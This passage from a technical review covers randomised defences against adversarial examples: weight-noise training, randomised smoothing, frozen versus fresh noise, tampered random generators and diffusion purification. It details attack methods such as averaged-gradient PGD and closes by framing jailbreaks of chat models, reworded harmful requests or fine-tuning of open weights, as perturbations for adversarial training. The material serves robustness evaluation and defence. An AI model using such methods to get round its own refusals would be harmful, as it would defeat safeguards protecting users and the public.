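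The inner search also had to use the noisy weights. When PGD ran on the noise-free weights and only the weight update used noise, one layer's noise coefficient α rose to 5.856, and final accuracy was 71.00% on clean images and 18.11% under PGD. He et al. suspect exploding gradients. The mismatch also favors larger noise during training, because large noise can overwhelm a perturbation tuned to the noise-free weights.

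### Voting over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, runs an ordinary classifier f on each copy, and returns the most common answer:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \Pr\big[f(x+\xi) = c\big], \qquad \xi \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023), in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, describe it as one of the most widely used ways to certify robustness, that is, to guarantee that no perturbation below some size changes the answer. If the top class has probability p_A and the runner-up p_B, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that the answer stays the same for every perturbation with an l2 length below

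$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The reason is that moving the image by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. In the worst case, a flat boundary at right angles to δ separates the two classes. The probability of the top class then falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂/σ), while the runner-up's rises to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖₂/σ), and the two meet when ‖δ‖₂ equals R. With σ = 0.25 and probabilities of 90% and 10%, R is 0.32. At 99% and 1% it is 0.58, a little more than the l2 budget of 0.50 in the last section.

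Nobody can compute p_A exactly, so the program counts the classifier's votes on noisy copies of the input and uses a lower confidence bound on p_A. Even if all 10,000 copies agree, the bound at 99.9% confidence is 0.9993, which limits the certified radius R to 3.2σ. Stronger noise (a larger σ) can therefore certify larger perturbations, but it lowers accuracy.

The proof does not depend on how f was trained, so the guarantee holds even if the training and test noise differ, as long as the formula uses the σ of the test noise. Designers still train f on noisy images because it must classify noisy copies well for the correct class to win the vote.

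### Test noise of another size or shape

Noise added only at test time can ruin a network's accuracy. In *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks*, Dziedzic and Krishnan (2020) added Gaussian noise to the weights of a CIFAR-10 network trained without noise. A standard deviation of 0.01 hardly affected clean accuracy but did not make the network more robust, and 0.02 reduced accuracy to chance. Training with the noise restored accuracy. A network trained this way could use noise with a standard deviation of 0.07 and become more robust, though it lost some accuracy on clean images.

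Weaker noise at test time than in training can do as much damage as stronger noise. Dahiya and colleagues tested a smoothed ResNet-110 on 500 CIFAR-10 images, using noise other than the Gaussian noise (σ = 0.25) on which its base classifier had trained. The table covers the 374 images that the smoothed model classified correctly under the original noise. The root-mean-square values follow from the definitions of the distributions.

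| Test noise | Root-mean-square change per value | Still correct | Wrong | No clear majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace, scale 0.25 | 0.35 | 282 | 48 | 44 |
| Gaussian with every sign made positive | 0.25 | 287 | 73 | 14 |
| Uniform, −0.25 to 0.25 | 0.14 | 128 | 235 | 11 |
| 0 or 1 at random | 0.71 | 154 | 113 | 107 |

The weakest noise did the most harm, probably because random noise in thousands of dimensions has a nearly constant length. On an image with 3,072 values, Gaussian noise with σ = 0.25 has a length of about 13.9, and almost every draw falls within half a unit of that. Uniform noise between −0.25 and 0.25 has a length of about 8.0, so images with uniform noise were much closer to their clean originals than any the network saw in training.

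The swap changed the shape of the noise as well as its size, so it does not prove that size was the cause. But Dziedzic and Krishnan found that size mattered much more than distribution for noise on the inputs of ordinary networks.

### Noise removed at test

By the same reasoning, a clean image is the most unusual input for a network trained only on noisy ones. Weber, Xu and colleagues (2020) met this problem in *RAB*, a defence against backdoor attacks. They train many networks, each on a copy of the training set with its own Gaussian noise added to every image, and take a majority vote. If the patterns an attacker hid in the training images are small enough, they provably do not change the vote. But the test images have no added noise, and this mismatch lowers accuracy.

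Weber and colleagues address this mismatch by giving each network one frozen noise vector and adding it to every test image. The vector's seed is a hash, a short code computed from the trained network's weights, so the same network always gets the same vector. They report that this improves accuracy. A frozen vector helps because it has the length and texture of the training noise.

Fresh noise at test time would also have matched the training images, but the proof treats each network as a fixed function of the training set and the test image. Computing the noise vector from the network keeps that function fixed. The guarantee covers patterns planted in the training data, but not attacks that perturb test images to fit the frozen vectors.

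Networks can also lose robustness without losing any clean accuracy. He and colleagues tested PNI with the noise switched off and got these accuracies under 7-step PGD:

| Network | Plain adversarial training | PNI, noise on | PNI, noise off |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 39.1% | 45.9% | 31.6% |
| ResNet-32 | 42.1% | 43.5% | 35.3% |
| ResNet-44 | 40.8% | 48.5% | 39.6% |
| ResNet-56 | 40.1% | 46.3% | 41.6% |
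| ResNet-20, four times as wide | 46.1% | 49.1% | 43.8% |

Clean accuracy rose slightly in all five networks when the noise was off, so they worked well with noise-free weights. Yet four of them were less robust than networks trained without PNI. He et al. argue that the noise regularises the network, which should produce better weights. The figures better fit the explanation that the noise made PGD less effective, both at test time and in the inner search during training. If so, the networks trained on weaker perturbations than plain adversarial training would have produced.

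### Attacks that average over the noise

A randomised model gives a different gradient every time it runs, and an attack that uses a single draw partly follows the noise. Expectation over transformation (EOT) instead looks for a perturbation that raises the average loss,

$$\max_{\delta\in S}\; \mathbb{E}_{r}\big[L(\theta, x+\delta, y; r)\big]$$

where r is all the randomness in one prediction. At each step it replaces the gradient with an average over K draws:

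$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \nabla_x L(\theta, x+\delta, y; r_k)$$

In the earlier linear model with 3,072 weights of 0.01, the worst perturbation within 8/255 lowers the score by 0.96 when there is no noise. With fresh Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.03 on every weight, the gradient for each pixel is its noisy weight, and a single draw has the right sign only 63% of the time. The table gives the average drop in the score for a one-step attack.

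| Attack | Noise when scoring | Drop in score |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient from one draw | New draw | 0.25 |
| Average of 10 draws | New draw | 0.68 |
| Average of 100 draws | New draw | 0.96 |
| Gradient from one draw | Same draw | 2.43 |

With one noise draw per gradient, the model looks almost four times as robust as it is. Averaging over draws removes this overestimate completely, because the noise has mean zero and the underlying weights are unchanged. In the last row, the attacker knows the frozen draw and can exploit the noise on each weight as well as the weight itself, which leaves this model far less robust than it would be with no noise.

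Real defences lose less accuracy to EOT. RobustNet adds fresh noise before every convolutional layer. Dziedzic and Krishnan found that EOT averaged over 10 noise draws lowered its accuracy by about 10% compared with standard PGD, and that more draws had little further effect. They also attacked PNI using EOT together with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's answer. PNI did no better than plain adversarial training for most perturbation sizes.

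He and colleagues never averaged gradients in their tests. Their main argument that PNI does not rely on gradient masking is that its accuracy under PGD levelled off at 40 steps and stayed above that of plain adversarial training up to 100. Extra steps average out some noise, but each step still follows a single draw, so the plateau may only mean that this attack has stopped improving. They also cite ZOO, a black-box attack that estimates gradients from output scores. It succeeded on 57.72% of 200 images with PNI, against nearly 80% without. This is weak evidence, since fresh noise corrupts those estimates too, and Carlini and colleagues warn that gradient-free attacks generally do badly on randomised models. The best evidence for PNI is a transfer test. Perturbations made on a PNI network fooled a plain adversarially trained network about as often as perturbations made on the plain network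 fooled the PNI one, so the noise had not made them noticeably worse.

Carlini and colleagues recommend a simple check before treating a failed attack on a randomised defence as evidence of robustness. The tester fixes one random draw for every prediction and attacks the resulting deterministic model. If the attack still fails, it is probably faulty, because the randomness that was supposed to stop it is gone. Once the attack succeeds, the tester gradually restores the randomness and confirms that the success rate falls. The check only validates the attack, so success against one fixed draw doesn't show that the defence fails with fresh noise.

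### Frozen noise that the attacker does not know

Fresh noise has a weakness that needs no gradients at all. If the model classifies an adversarial image correctly with probability p on each try, an attacker who submits it N times gets the correct label every time with probability

$$p^N$$

If a model with fresh noise withstands each try with 98% probability, it withstands 100 independent tries with 13% probability. A frozen model gives the same answer to the same input each time, so repetition gains nothing. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, call the attacker's gain from repetition the nag factor, after children who ask until a parent gives in. It applies where attackers can retry easily and need only one success, as with uploads to a content filter.

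They state the result as pᴺ ≤ q, where q is the frozen model's chance of being right. For a single image this need not hold. The frozen model is either right or wrong, and if the frozen draw happens to be a bad one for that image, q is 0 while pᴺ is still positive. The inequality holds on average over the choice of the frozen draw d:

$$\mathbb{E}_d\big[q_d(x)\big] = p(x) \;\ge\; p(x)^N$$

The inequality holds after averaging over test images, but one unlucky frozen noise draw can do worse on a whole test set than fresh noise does over a few tries.

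The decline also depends on how the errors are spread across images. If the model has a 98% chance of classifying each image correctly per try, accuracy after 100 tries is 13%. If it always classifies 90% of images correctly and has an 80% chance per try on the other 10%, the average per try is again 98%, but accuracy after 100 tries is 90%. By Jensen's inequality, 13% is the lowest accuracy after 100 tries that this average allows.

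Voting makes most images safer against repeated tries because it pushes the chance of a correct prediction towards 0 or 1, but borderline images remain vulnerable. With two classes and a vote over 100 copies, an image survives 100 tries with a probability above 99% if each copy is classified correctly 70% of the time. If each copy is classified correctly 60% of the time, the vote is right about 97% of the time, and the image has only about a 6% chance of surviving 100 tries.

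Lucas and colleagues measured the effect on CIFAR-10 by classifying 100,000 noisy copies of each test image and grouping the answers into votes of different sizes. With repeated tries, fresh smoothing fell below frozen smoothing at every vote size, including the size of 100 that Cohen and colleagues used.

Keeping the frozen draw secret adds little protection against an attacker who knows the noise distribution. If EOT finds a perturbation that fools the model on 70% of draws, that perturbation has a 70% chance of fooling a model frozen at a secret random draw, the same as on one try against fresh noise. If it fails, the attacker must change the perturbation, but the search is easier because the frozen model always gives the same output for the same input. Under fresh noise, by contrast, when Dziedzic and Krishnan ran a gradient-free attack on RobustNet, only about 20% of the attack's starting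 points were still adversarial when the model saw them again.

Carlini and colleagues say a legitimate secret must be easy to replace and impossible to extract through queries. A frozen seed is easy to replace, but whether it resists extraction depends on the model. In a linear model with weights w and frozen noise v added to the input, an attacker who knows w can subtract the noise-free score from the observed score to get w·v, and v affects the output only through this value.

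### Frozen noise that the attacker knows

Lucas and colleagues also ran PGD against smoothing with fresh noise and against a frozen version whose noise the attacker knew. Robust accuracy was the same in both cases once the vote used about five noisy copies. They made the same comparison on a second defence, which adds noise to an image and then adjusts it slightly to raise its score under an energy-based model, a network that rates how natural an input looks. Fresh and frozen noise gave nearly identical results, even with a single noisy copy. Freezing the noise lowered robust accuracy more for diffusion purification, which the next section covers.

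They conclude that smoothing gets its practical robustness from combining several answers near the original image, not from unpredictability. Knowing the noise helps the attacker much less here than in the linear example because the noise in that example was on the weights, which changes the gradient. Noise on the input only moves the point at which the attacker computes the gradient, and in a linear model the gradient is the same at every point. The smoothing result therefore doesn't show that freezing weight noise like PNI's is safe. It also depends on the strength of PGD, since an attack that made poor use of the frozen vectors would produce the same result.

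Freezing the noise invalidates the certificate. The formula for R relies on a limit on how fast the vote over all possible noise can change as the image changes. A set of 100 fixed vectors is a fair sample of that noise only if the image does not depend on them. An attacker who knows the vectors can look for a perturbation that flips just over half of those 100 noisy copies, even if it would flip few others. Lucas and colleagues found no sign that PGD could exploit this, but they leave open how much knowing the seed would help a better attack.

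One advantage of a frozen model is that testers can search it by brute force. Lucas and colleagues pick between one and six directions around an image and try every point on a grid, from 1,001 points in one dimension to about half a million in six. They check whether PGD finds the same vulnerable images in the same small space. On an undefended network, PGD with 10 restarts found all of them. On a network with k-Winners-Take-All, a defence with misleading gradients, the grid found 95% of the vulnerable images found by any method, while PGD found 63% with one start and 91% with 20. On a randomised model, a grid point that fails once may succeed the next time, so the comparison would mean much less.

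### A tampered noise source

All of this assumes that the noise has the distribution the designer intended. But programs take their random numbers from a generator in a software library, on a chip or at a cloud provider, and someone may have altered it. Dahiya and colleagues showed that such a change can make a certificate false.

The formula for R multiplies by the σ that the designer chose, even if the actual noise is weaker. Weaker noise makes the copies agree more often, which raises p_A and inflates R. For a classifier with a flat boundary, replacing Gaussian noise (σ = 0.25) with uniform noise between −0.25 and 0.25 overstates the radius by a factor of √3, or about 1.7. In the experiment with swapped noise, uniform noise inflated the radius by more than half for 35% of the images that kept their predicted class. In tests by Cohen and colleagues on ImageNet, an attacker allowed 1.5 times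 the true radius found an adversarial example 17% of the time, and 53% of the time when allowed twice the radius. An attacker can also make the radius look too small, so the user wastes computation on more samples.

Replacing the noise outright is easy to notice because accuracy drops, so Dahiya and colleagues made small changes inside the generator that left the Gaussian noise lopsided or slightly too concentrated. The largest overstatement of the radius they report is a factor of 81, but this is the maximum over all the images and comes from the crudest change, which a standard normality test easily detects from 5,000 samples. The subtlest change passed the same test at a significance level of 0.01, though it would have failed at the more common 0.05. It overstated the radius by a factor of 6 at most and more than doubled it for only 4% of images.

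The randomness tests of NIST, the American standards agency, are a poor safeguard at their minimum settings. Some accept samples as short as 100 bits, but the subtler changes were detectable only in samples longer than 100,000 bits. NIST designed the tests for cryptography, where the main danger is an attacker predicting the next number. Smoothing needs the right distribution, so Dahiya and colleagues recommend testing the Gaussian samples themselves, about 100,000 at a time. They also recommend using several tests, since none of those they tried caught every attack. Frozen noise is easier to audit because it needs checking only once, but someone may still have chosen a vector that passes instead of drawing it at random.

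### Testing with more than one seed

A single evaluation seed can make a defence look too strong or too weak, and the earlier linear example shows both errors. If the tester computes the attack on one noise draw and evaluates it on another, the score drops by 0.25, whereas a proper attack would lower it by 0.96. If the program resets its seed before every prediction, the attack and the evaluation share the same noise, and the score drops by 2.43. That figure is right for a product with known frozen noise, but it badly understates the robustness of one that will draw fresh noise.

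Frozen noise also adds random error that a larger test set does not average out, because every test image shares the same vector. Suppose accuracy under attack varies between frozen draws with a standard deviation of 5 points. If two equally good defences are each tested on one draw, the difference between their measured accuracies has a standard deviation of about 7 points, which is more than PNI's advantage over plain adversarial training on ResNet-20. With five draws each, it falls to about 3 points. Detecting rare bad draws takes many more. If ten random draws all do well, the true share of bad ones could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

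Variation across noise seeds is also separate from variation across training seeds. He et al. report PNI's 45.94% with a spread of 0.11 points over five trials. They give no spread for the clean accuracy of plain networks, which suggests that the trials repeated the test on one trained network. If so, the small spread does not show how much the result would change with a second training run.

A sound test of a defence that adds its own noise would go roughly as follows.

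1. State whether the product will use fresh noise, frozen noise or none, and what the attacker knows about it. The main result should come from that condition.
2. Freeze the noise, give the attack full knowledge of it, and confirm that the attack works. Run gradient-free attacks here too, where randomness can't hide their successes.
3. Restore fresh noise and attack with EOT. Keep increasing both the number of draws per step and the number of steps until accuracy stops falling.
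4. Score the perturbations on noise that the attack did not use, unless the threat model says that the attacker knows the noise. For fresh noise, report accuracy after one try and after many.
5. Switch the noise off and attack again, to see how much robustness the weights have by themselves.
6. Repeat everything over several training seeds, with several noise seeds for each trained network, and report the worst result along with the average.

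## Diffusion purification when the attacker knows the noise

Diffusion purification adds noise to an image, then removes it with a diffusion model before classification. A diffusion model is a network trained to predict the noise in a noisy image. Designers can put one in front of an ordinary classifier without retraining either. Neither network trains on attacks, so the defence can't overfit to a training attack as FGSM training does. The diffusion model trains only on Gaussian noise.

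*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced DiffPure, the best-known version of diffusion purification, and reported 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. Later attacks lowered this to 43–56%. When the attacker also knows the noise, a standard diffusion purifier has only 17–24% robust accuracy.

### How the defence works

The forward process mixes the image x with one draw of Gaussian noise, ε_f:

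$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon_f$$

ᾱₜ falls from almost 1 towards 0 as t grows, so a higher t means a noisier image. To generate a picture, a diffusion model starts from pure noise at t = 1,000. Purification goes only to about t = 100, where ᾱ is about 0.90. With pixel values scaled from −1 to 1, the noise then typically changes a pixel by about 40 brightness levels, five times the attacker's 8.

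A network ε_θ then estimates the noise, and the program removes a little of it at a time. In the DDPM version (denoising diffusion probabilistic model), every step also adds a small new draw, εₜ:

$$x_{t-1} = \frac{x_t - c_t\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}} + \sigma_t\,\epsilon_t, \qquad c_t = \frac{1-\alpha_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}$$

Here ᾱₜ is the product of the α values up to step t, cₜ sets how much of the estimated noise the step removes, and σₜ sets the size of the new noise. The DDIM version (denoising diffusion implicit model) estimates the clean image and moves to the next lower noise level without drawing anything:

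$$\hat x_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}, \qquad x_{t-1} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,\hat x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)$$

A DDPM prediction depends on the noise drawn in the forward process and on new noise drawn at each reverse step, while a DDIM prediction depends only on the forward noise. DiffPure uses a continuous-time equivalent of DDPM with a larger network.

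More noise hides more of the perturbation but also more of the image. Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) found in *ADBM* that increasing the number of forward steps from 100 to 150 raised robust accuracy from 42.16% to 49.02% but lowered clean accuracy from 92.38% to 87.89%.

Nie and colleagues attribute the robustness to the forward noise, which provably brings the distributions of clean and attacked images closer together. But this result concerns the distribution over all possible noise. For any particular draw, changing x to x + δ shifts the noisy image by √ᾱₜ δ, so about 95% of the perturbation remains, and only the denoiser could remove it.

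### Stronger attacks on fresh noise

An attacker needs the gradient through about a hundred network evaluations, and storing them all takes too much memory. Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which uses little memory because it computes the gradient by solving a second equation. According to *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (2025), this gradient is exact in theory but depends on the numerical solver in practice. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) instead computed gradients directly through a surrogate process.

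Gradient checkpointing avoids the approximation by saving the intermediate images and noise draws, then recomputing one step at a time while working backwards. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) and *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (Du, Hill and Cai, 2026) both used it for their attacks. The table lists estimates for DiffPure's type of model on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with fresh noise.

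| Evaluation | Gradient | Draws averaged per step | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | Adjoint | Several | 70.64% |
| Liu and colleagues, 20 steps | Exact | 1 | 69.04% |
| Liu and colleagues, 20 steps | Exact | 10 | 55.96% |
| Liu and colleagues, 200 steps | Exact | 20 | 48.93% |
| Du and colleagues | Exact | 20 | 45.69% |

Exact gradients from a single draw barely improved on the original result. EOT with ten draws lowered accuracy by another 13 points, and by 12 or 13 points for each of the three other purifiers that Liu and colleagues tested. Their stronger attack lowered accuracy by another seven points, so ten draws and 20 steps were too few.

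Scoring is also difficult because a weak perturbation may succeed once by luck. Liu and colleagues found that AutoAttack's version for randomised models stopped searching as soon as a perturbation fooled the model once, though the model often classified the perturbed image correctly under new noise. After they changed the program to test each candidate 20 times, DiffPure's accuracy fell from 62.11% to 56.25%.

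Counting an attack's lucky success as final, by contrast, makes the defence look too weak. DiffAttack, an earlier attack with a surrogate loss, had reported 46.88% accuracy for a DiffPure-type model. When Du and colleagues retested its perturbations by averaging the classifier's outputs over 50 new purifications, accuracy was 61.57%.

### Giving the attacker the noise

An attacker who learns the random seed can reproduce every noise draw. Liu and colleagues tested this case on 1,024 CIFAR-10 images with a DDPM purifier in front of a WideResNet-28-10. The classifier alone had 95.12% clean accuracy and no robustness.

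| Noise the attacker knows | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 47.27% |
| Forward draw | 45.41% |
| Reverse draws | 35.25% |
| Both | 16.80% |

Accuracy falls by 2 points when the attacker knows the forward draw, by 12 when the attacker knows the reverse draws, and by 30 when the attacker knows both. Hiding either source of noise is evidently enough to misdirect much of the attack. The DDIM purifier's only randomness is the forward draw, and it lost almost all its robustness once the attacker knew that draw. This is strong evidence against the idea that forward noise removes perturbations, because the model still adds the noise when the attacker knows it.

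In an intermediate test, the attacker knew 128 possible sets of noise but not which one the model would use. A one-step perturbation along the average gradient raised the loss much less than one computed for a single known set. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that no single direction is harmful under all the noise. But the test used only 128 images, and a one-step attack could easily miss such a direction.

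### Why a frozen DiffPure looked robust

Lucas and colleagues had reached nearly the opposite conclusion from a similar experiment. Robust accuracy was 67% when they reset DiffPure's seed before each prediction, 83% when the model alternated between two noise patterns, and 88% with fresh noise. Three patterns were enough to match fresh noise. They inferred that most of the robustness comes from denoising rather than randomness.

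| | Lucas and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | DiffPure | DDPM and DDIM purifiers with a smaller network |
| Noise held fixed | Initial noise, which they call the only random part | Forward, reverse or both |
| Attack | AutoAttack's version of PGD | 20-step PGD, with ten-draw EOT if the noise is unknown |
| Gradient | From the original code, built around the adjoint method | Exact |
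| Accuracy with fresh noise | 88% | 47.27% (DDPM) |
| Accuracy with fixed noise | 67% | 16.80% (DDPM) |

The 88% accuracy suggests that the attack was weak. DiffPure classifies only about 89% of clean images correctly, so the attack had almost no effect, and even the original evaluation found only 70.64% accuracy under attack. The result with three noise patterns also suggests a weak attack. An attacker who knows all three can average the gradient over them, which is much easier than averaging over all possible noise. If accuracy still matches the fresh-noise figure, the attack probably didn't use that knowledge.

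Poor gradients are the most likely reason, since better attacks with exact gradients greatly lowered DiffPure's accuracy under fresh noise. But neither paper reports a result for DiffPure's own model with exact gradients and all its noise fixed, which would show whether this explanation is right.

The two groups may also have fixed different parts of the noise. Nie and colleagues describe denoising as solving a stochastic equation, which involves drawing noise throughout, whereas Lucas and colleagues describe it as deterministic. If their reset fixed only the initial noise, the attacker still didn't know the reverse draws. That alone could have kept accuracy high. But this explanation fits poorly with their 21-point drop, because Liu and colleagues' DDPM purifier lost only two points when the attacker knew the forward draw.

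Counting lucky successes could have inflated the 88% but not the 67%, because a perturbation that fools a fully frozen model once will always fool it. The choice of model probably matters less, since DiffPure was about 9 points more robust than the smaller DDPM purifier under the same ten-draw attack. A different budget is another possible explanation, because DiffPure's original tests included an l2 attack, against which Liu and colleagues measured 75.78% instead of 55.96%. Nobody has tested these explanations separately.

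Both groups found that freezing the noise sharply reduces robustness, by 21 points in one case and 30 in the other. They disagree mainly about how much robustness remains. Each estimate of what remains is an upper bound from a particular attack, so the lower one deserves more weight, though it comes from a different model.

### What remains when the noise is fixed

*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Liu and Wei, 2025) supports the lower figure. Its DDPM purifier had 71.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD and 59.3% with EOT, but 23.7% when the attack and the test used the same noise. On ImageNet, at a budget of 4/255, accuracy fell from 63.7% to 29.5%.

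The ImageNet figures come from BPDA, an attack that computes gradients as if the purifier returned its input unchanged. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) finds that this approximation suits simple filters but not diffusion purifiers, which change even clean images considerably. True robustness on ImageNet is therefore probably below 29.5%.

The purifier protects the remaining images without restoring the original pictures. In Liu and Wei's tests, DDPM purification increased the average l2 distance between an attacked image and its clean original from 1.08 to 3.64. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* likewise finds that purifiers usually smooth or redirect a perturbation and rarely undo it.

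Most of this movement depends on the noise. Purifying one image with different noise moved it in only weakly related directions, with an average correlation of 0.22. When Liu and Wei fixed the noise and varied the perturbation, the correlation was 0.93, so the image's whole neighbourhood moved in nearly the same direction. The neighbourhood also shrank, from a radius of 1.00 around its centre to about 0.24.

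Liu and Wei measure the shrinkage with a compression rate, which for a perturbation δ and fixed noise ξ is

$$\mathrm{CR} = \frac{\lVert f_\xi(x+\delta) - f_\xi(x)\rVert}{\lVert\delta\rVert}$$

where f_ξ is the purifier. They average it over random perturbations of about the attacker's size. For DDPM the average is 0.231, so a perturbation of 8/255 typically reaches the classifier at the strength of one of about 1.8/255. Even an ordinary classifier withstands attacks that small on some images. Liu and Wei measured how large an attack the classifier withstands on each purified image, and used this to predict the robustness of three purifiers.

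| Purifier, t = 100 | Compression rate | Predicted accuracy | Accuracy with known noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM | 0.231 | 26.0% | 23.7% |
| DDPM without the forward noise | 0.195 | 40.9% | 34.9% |
| DDIM | 0.281 | 10.6% | 10.9% |

The predictions are fairly good, considering they require no attack on the purifier. Removing the forward noise made the model more robust to an attacker who knows the noise, which contradicts the original explanation even more directly than the DDIM result does.

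A simple case explains why denoising compresses some perturbations and not others. If images followed a Gaussian distribution with variance σ² in some direction, a denoising step of size h would multiply a perturbation in that direction by

$$1-\frac{h}{\sigma^2}$$

If h/σ² is 0.02, 13% of the perturbation remains after a hundred steps. In a direction where the variance of images is 100 times as large, 98% remains. The purifier thus removes changes that look unlike natural images and keeps those that resemble natural variation. An attacker can concentrate on the changes it keeps, which would explain why two of the three purifiers did worse than the average compression rate predicts.

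### Is hidden noise a real defence?

Liu and Wei attribute the rest of the measured robustness to gradient masking. For a given noise draw, they compared the EOT perturbation with the one an attacker who knew that draw would choose. The average correlation was 0.17, not much above the 0.08 between perturbations made for two different draws. They therefore regard EOT as a transfer attack, which optimises a perturbation against one model and then applies it to another.

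This description fits, but EOT is still the right test for a product that draws fresh noise for each prediction. The attacker cannot know the draw, so EOT looks for a perturbation that raises the average loss. The 17–24% applies to a product with frozen noise that the attacker knows. For fresh noise, the EOT results are the relevant upper bounds, and an attacker who can retry will do better than in those results.

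In their 2026 tests, Du and colleagues averaged out the noise instead of freezing it. They purified each image 50 times and averaged the classifier's outputs, which makes the prediction nearly deterministic.

| Purifier | Clean, 1 purification | Clean, 50 | Under attack, 1 | Under attack, 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure type | 89.00% | 93.33% | 45.69% | 42.75% |
| DDPM | 85.69% | 92.94% | 40.20% | 35.29% |

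Averaging slightly lowered robust accuracy, but the DDPM model still kept about twice the 16.80% that Liu and colleagues found with a single known draw. Some of the robustness therefore doesn't seem to depend on the noise being unpredictable. A plausible reason, which Liu and colleagues give in their comparison with randomised smoothing, is that averaging over many noise draws can smooth a loss surface that is steep for a single draw. However, the attack averaged only 20 draws per step, so it may have missed some harmful perturbations.

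Averaging also takes 50 times as much computation per prediction. Even then, 42.75% is far below what the best CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's collection from the RobustBench leaderboard reaches under AutoAttack at the same perturbation budget, which is 75.28%.

### Adversarial training for the denoiser

Liu and colleagues' remedy is Adversarial Denoising Diffusion Training (ADDT), which adds an inner maximisation to the training of the diffusion model and leaves the classifier unchanged. For each training image, the program

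1. picks a noise level t and a tiny random perturbation δ;
2. maps δ to values that look like Gaussian noise, and adds them to the image together with ordinary noise;
3. has the diffusion model estimate the clean image in one step, and the classifier label the estimate;
4. changes δ to raise the classification loss, and repeats from step 2 until it has made five such changes;
5. updates the diffusion model so that it reconstructs the original image better from the final mixture.

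Rank-based Gaussian mapping is needed because diffusion models are designed for Gaussian noise. It draws as many Gaussian values as δ has entries, then replaces the largest entry with the largest value, the next largest with the next, and so on. If δ is (0.02, −0.01, 0.005) and the draws are −0.3, 1.2 and 0.4, the result is (1.2, −0.3, 0.4). The mapping preserves the order of the entries but not their sizes. Gradients can't pass through the sorting, so the program adds the gradient for the mapped values directly to δ.

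If ε_δ stands for the mapped perturbation and ε for ordinary noise, the training input is

$$x'_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\Big(\sqrt{1-\lambda_t^2}\;\epsilon + \lambda_t\,\epsilon_\delta\Big), \qquad \lambda_t = 0.03\,\sqrt{\frac{\bar\alpha_t}{1-\bar\alpha_t}}$$

with λₜ capped at 0.3. Below the cap, this is equivalent to adding a perturbation with a standard deviation of 0.03 to the clean image, a size chosen to resemble real attacks. At t = 100, λ is about 0.09, so the adversarial part contributes less than 1% of the noise variance.

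The next table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with fresh noise.

| Attack | DiffPure | DiffPure with ADDT | DDPM | DDPM with ADDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 20 steps, 10 draws | 55.96% | 62.11% | 47.27% | 51.46% |
| PGD, 200 steps, 20 draws | 48.93% | 55.76% | 41.02% | 46.19% |
| Corrected AutoAttack | 56.25% | 58.20% | 46.88% | 48.63% |

ADDT gains five to seven points under the strongest attack, but only about two under AutoAttack. Clean accuracy hardly changes. Further training on clean images left the DDPM purifier at 47.27%, and training with perturbations chosen to increase the reconstruction error left it at 46.97%, so the gain comes from the classifier's guidance.

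Robust accuracy also rose when the attacker knew all the noise, especially for purifiers with few denoising steps. This is better evidence of improved denoising than the gains with fresh noise, which could also come from less useful gradients. Adding more random draws to DiffPure's denoising raised its accuracy under the ten-draw attack from 55.96% to 59.77% but lowered clean accuracy by four points. Liu and colleagues argue that this gain comes from misdirecting the attack. If so, it should disappear once the attacker knows the draws.

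The choice of training perturbation also matters here. When Liu and colleagues skipped the mapping and trained the DDPM purifier on ordinary l-infinity perturbations, accuracy was 52.64% against l-infinity attacks and 68.55% against l2 attacks. Accuracy was 51.46% and 70.12% with the mapping, and 47.27% and 69.34% without ADDT. The mapped perturbations may therefore transfer slightly better to another attack shape, though differences this small on 1,024 images could be due to chance. Skipping the mapping also made the diffusion model clearly worse at generating images.

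ADDT trains on all 1,000 noise levels, but the defence uses only the lowest hundred. It also trains on one-step reconstructions, while the DDPM purifier normally takes a hundred steps. Closing these gaps might help, particularly on larger images, where the gains have been small. On ImageNet, at a budget of 4/255, ADDT raised accuracy under the 20-step attack from 46.92% to 48.02%. Under the 200-step attack, accuracy rose from 35.31% to 35.83%, a difference of about five images.

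## Language models attacked outside their training range

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help building a weapon. An attacker can try to get around this by rewording the request or, if the model's weights are public, by training the model further. The model should still refuse in both cases, so the reworded request and the altered weights are perturbations in the same sense as noise on an image.

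### Why training perturbs embeddings when attackers write text

Let x̂ be an altered harmful request, y_h a harmful response to it and y_s a refusal. According to Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025), in *MixAT*, adversarial training for language models usually minimises a loss of the form

$$\log p_\theta(y_h \mid \hat x) \;-\; \log p_\theta(y_s \mid \hat x)$$

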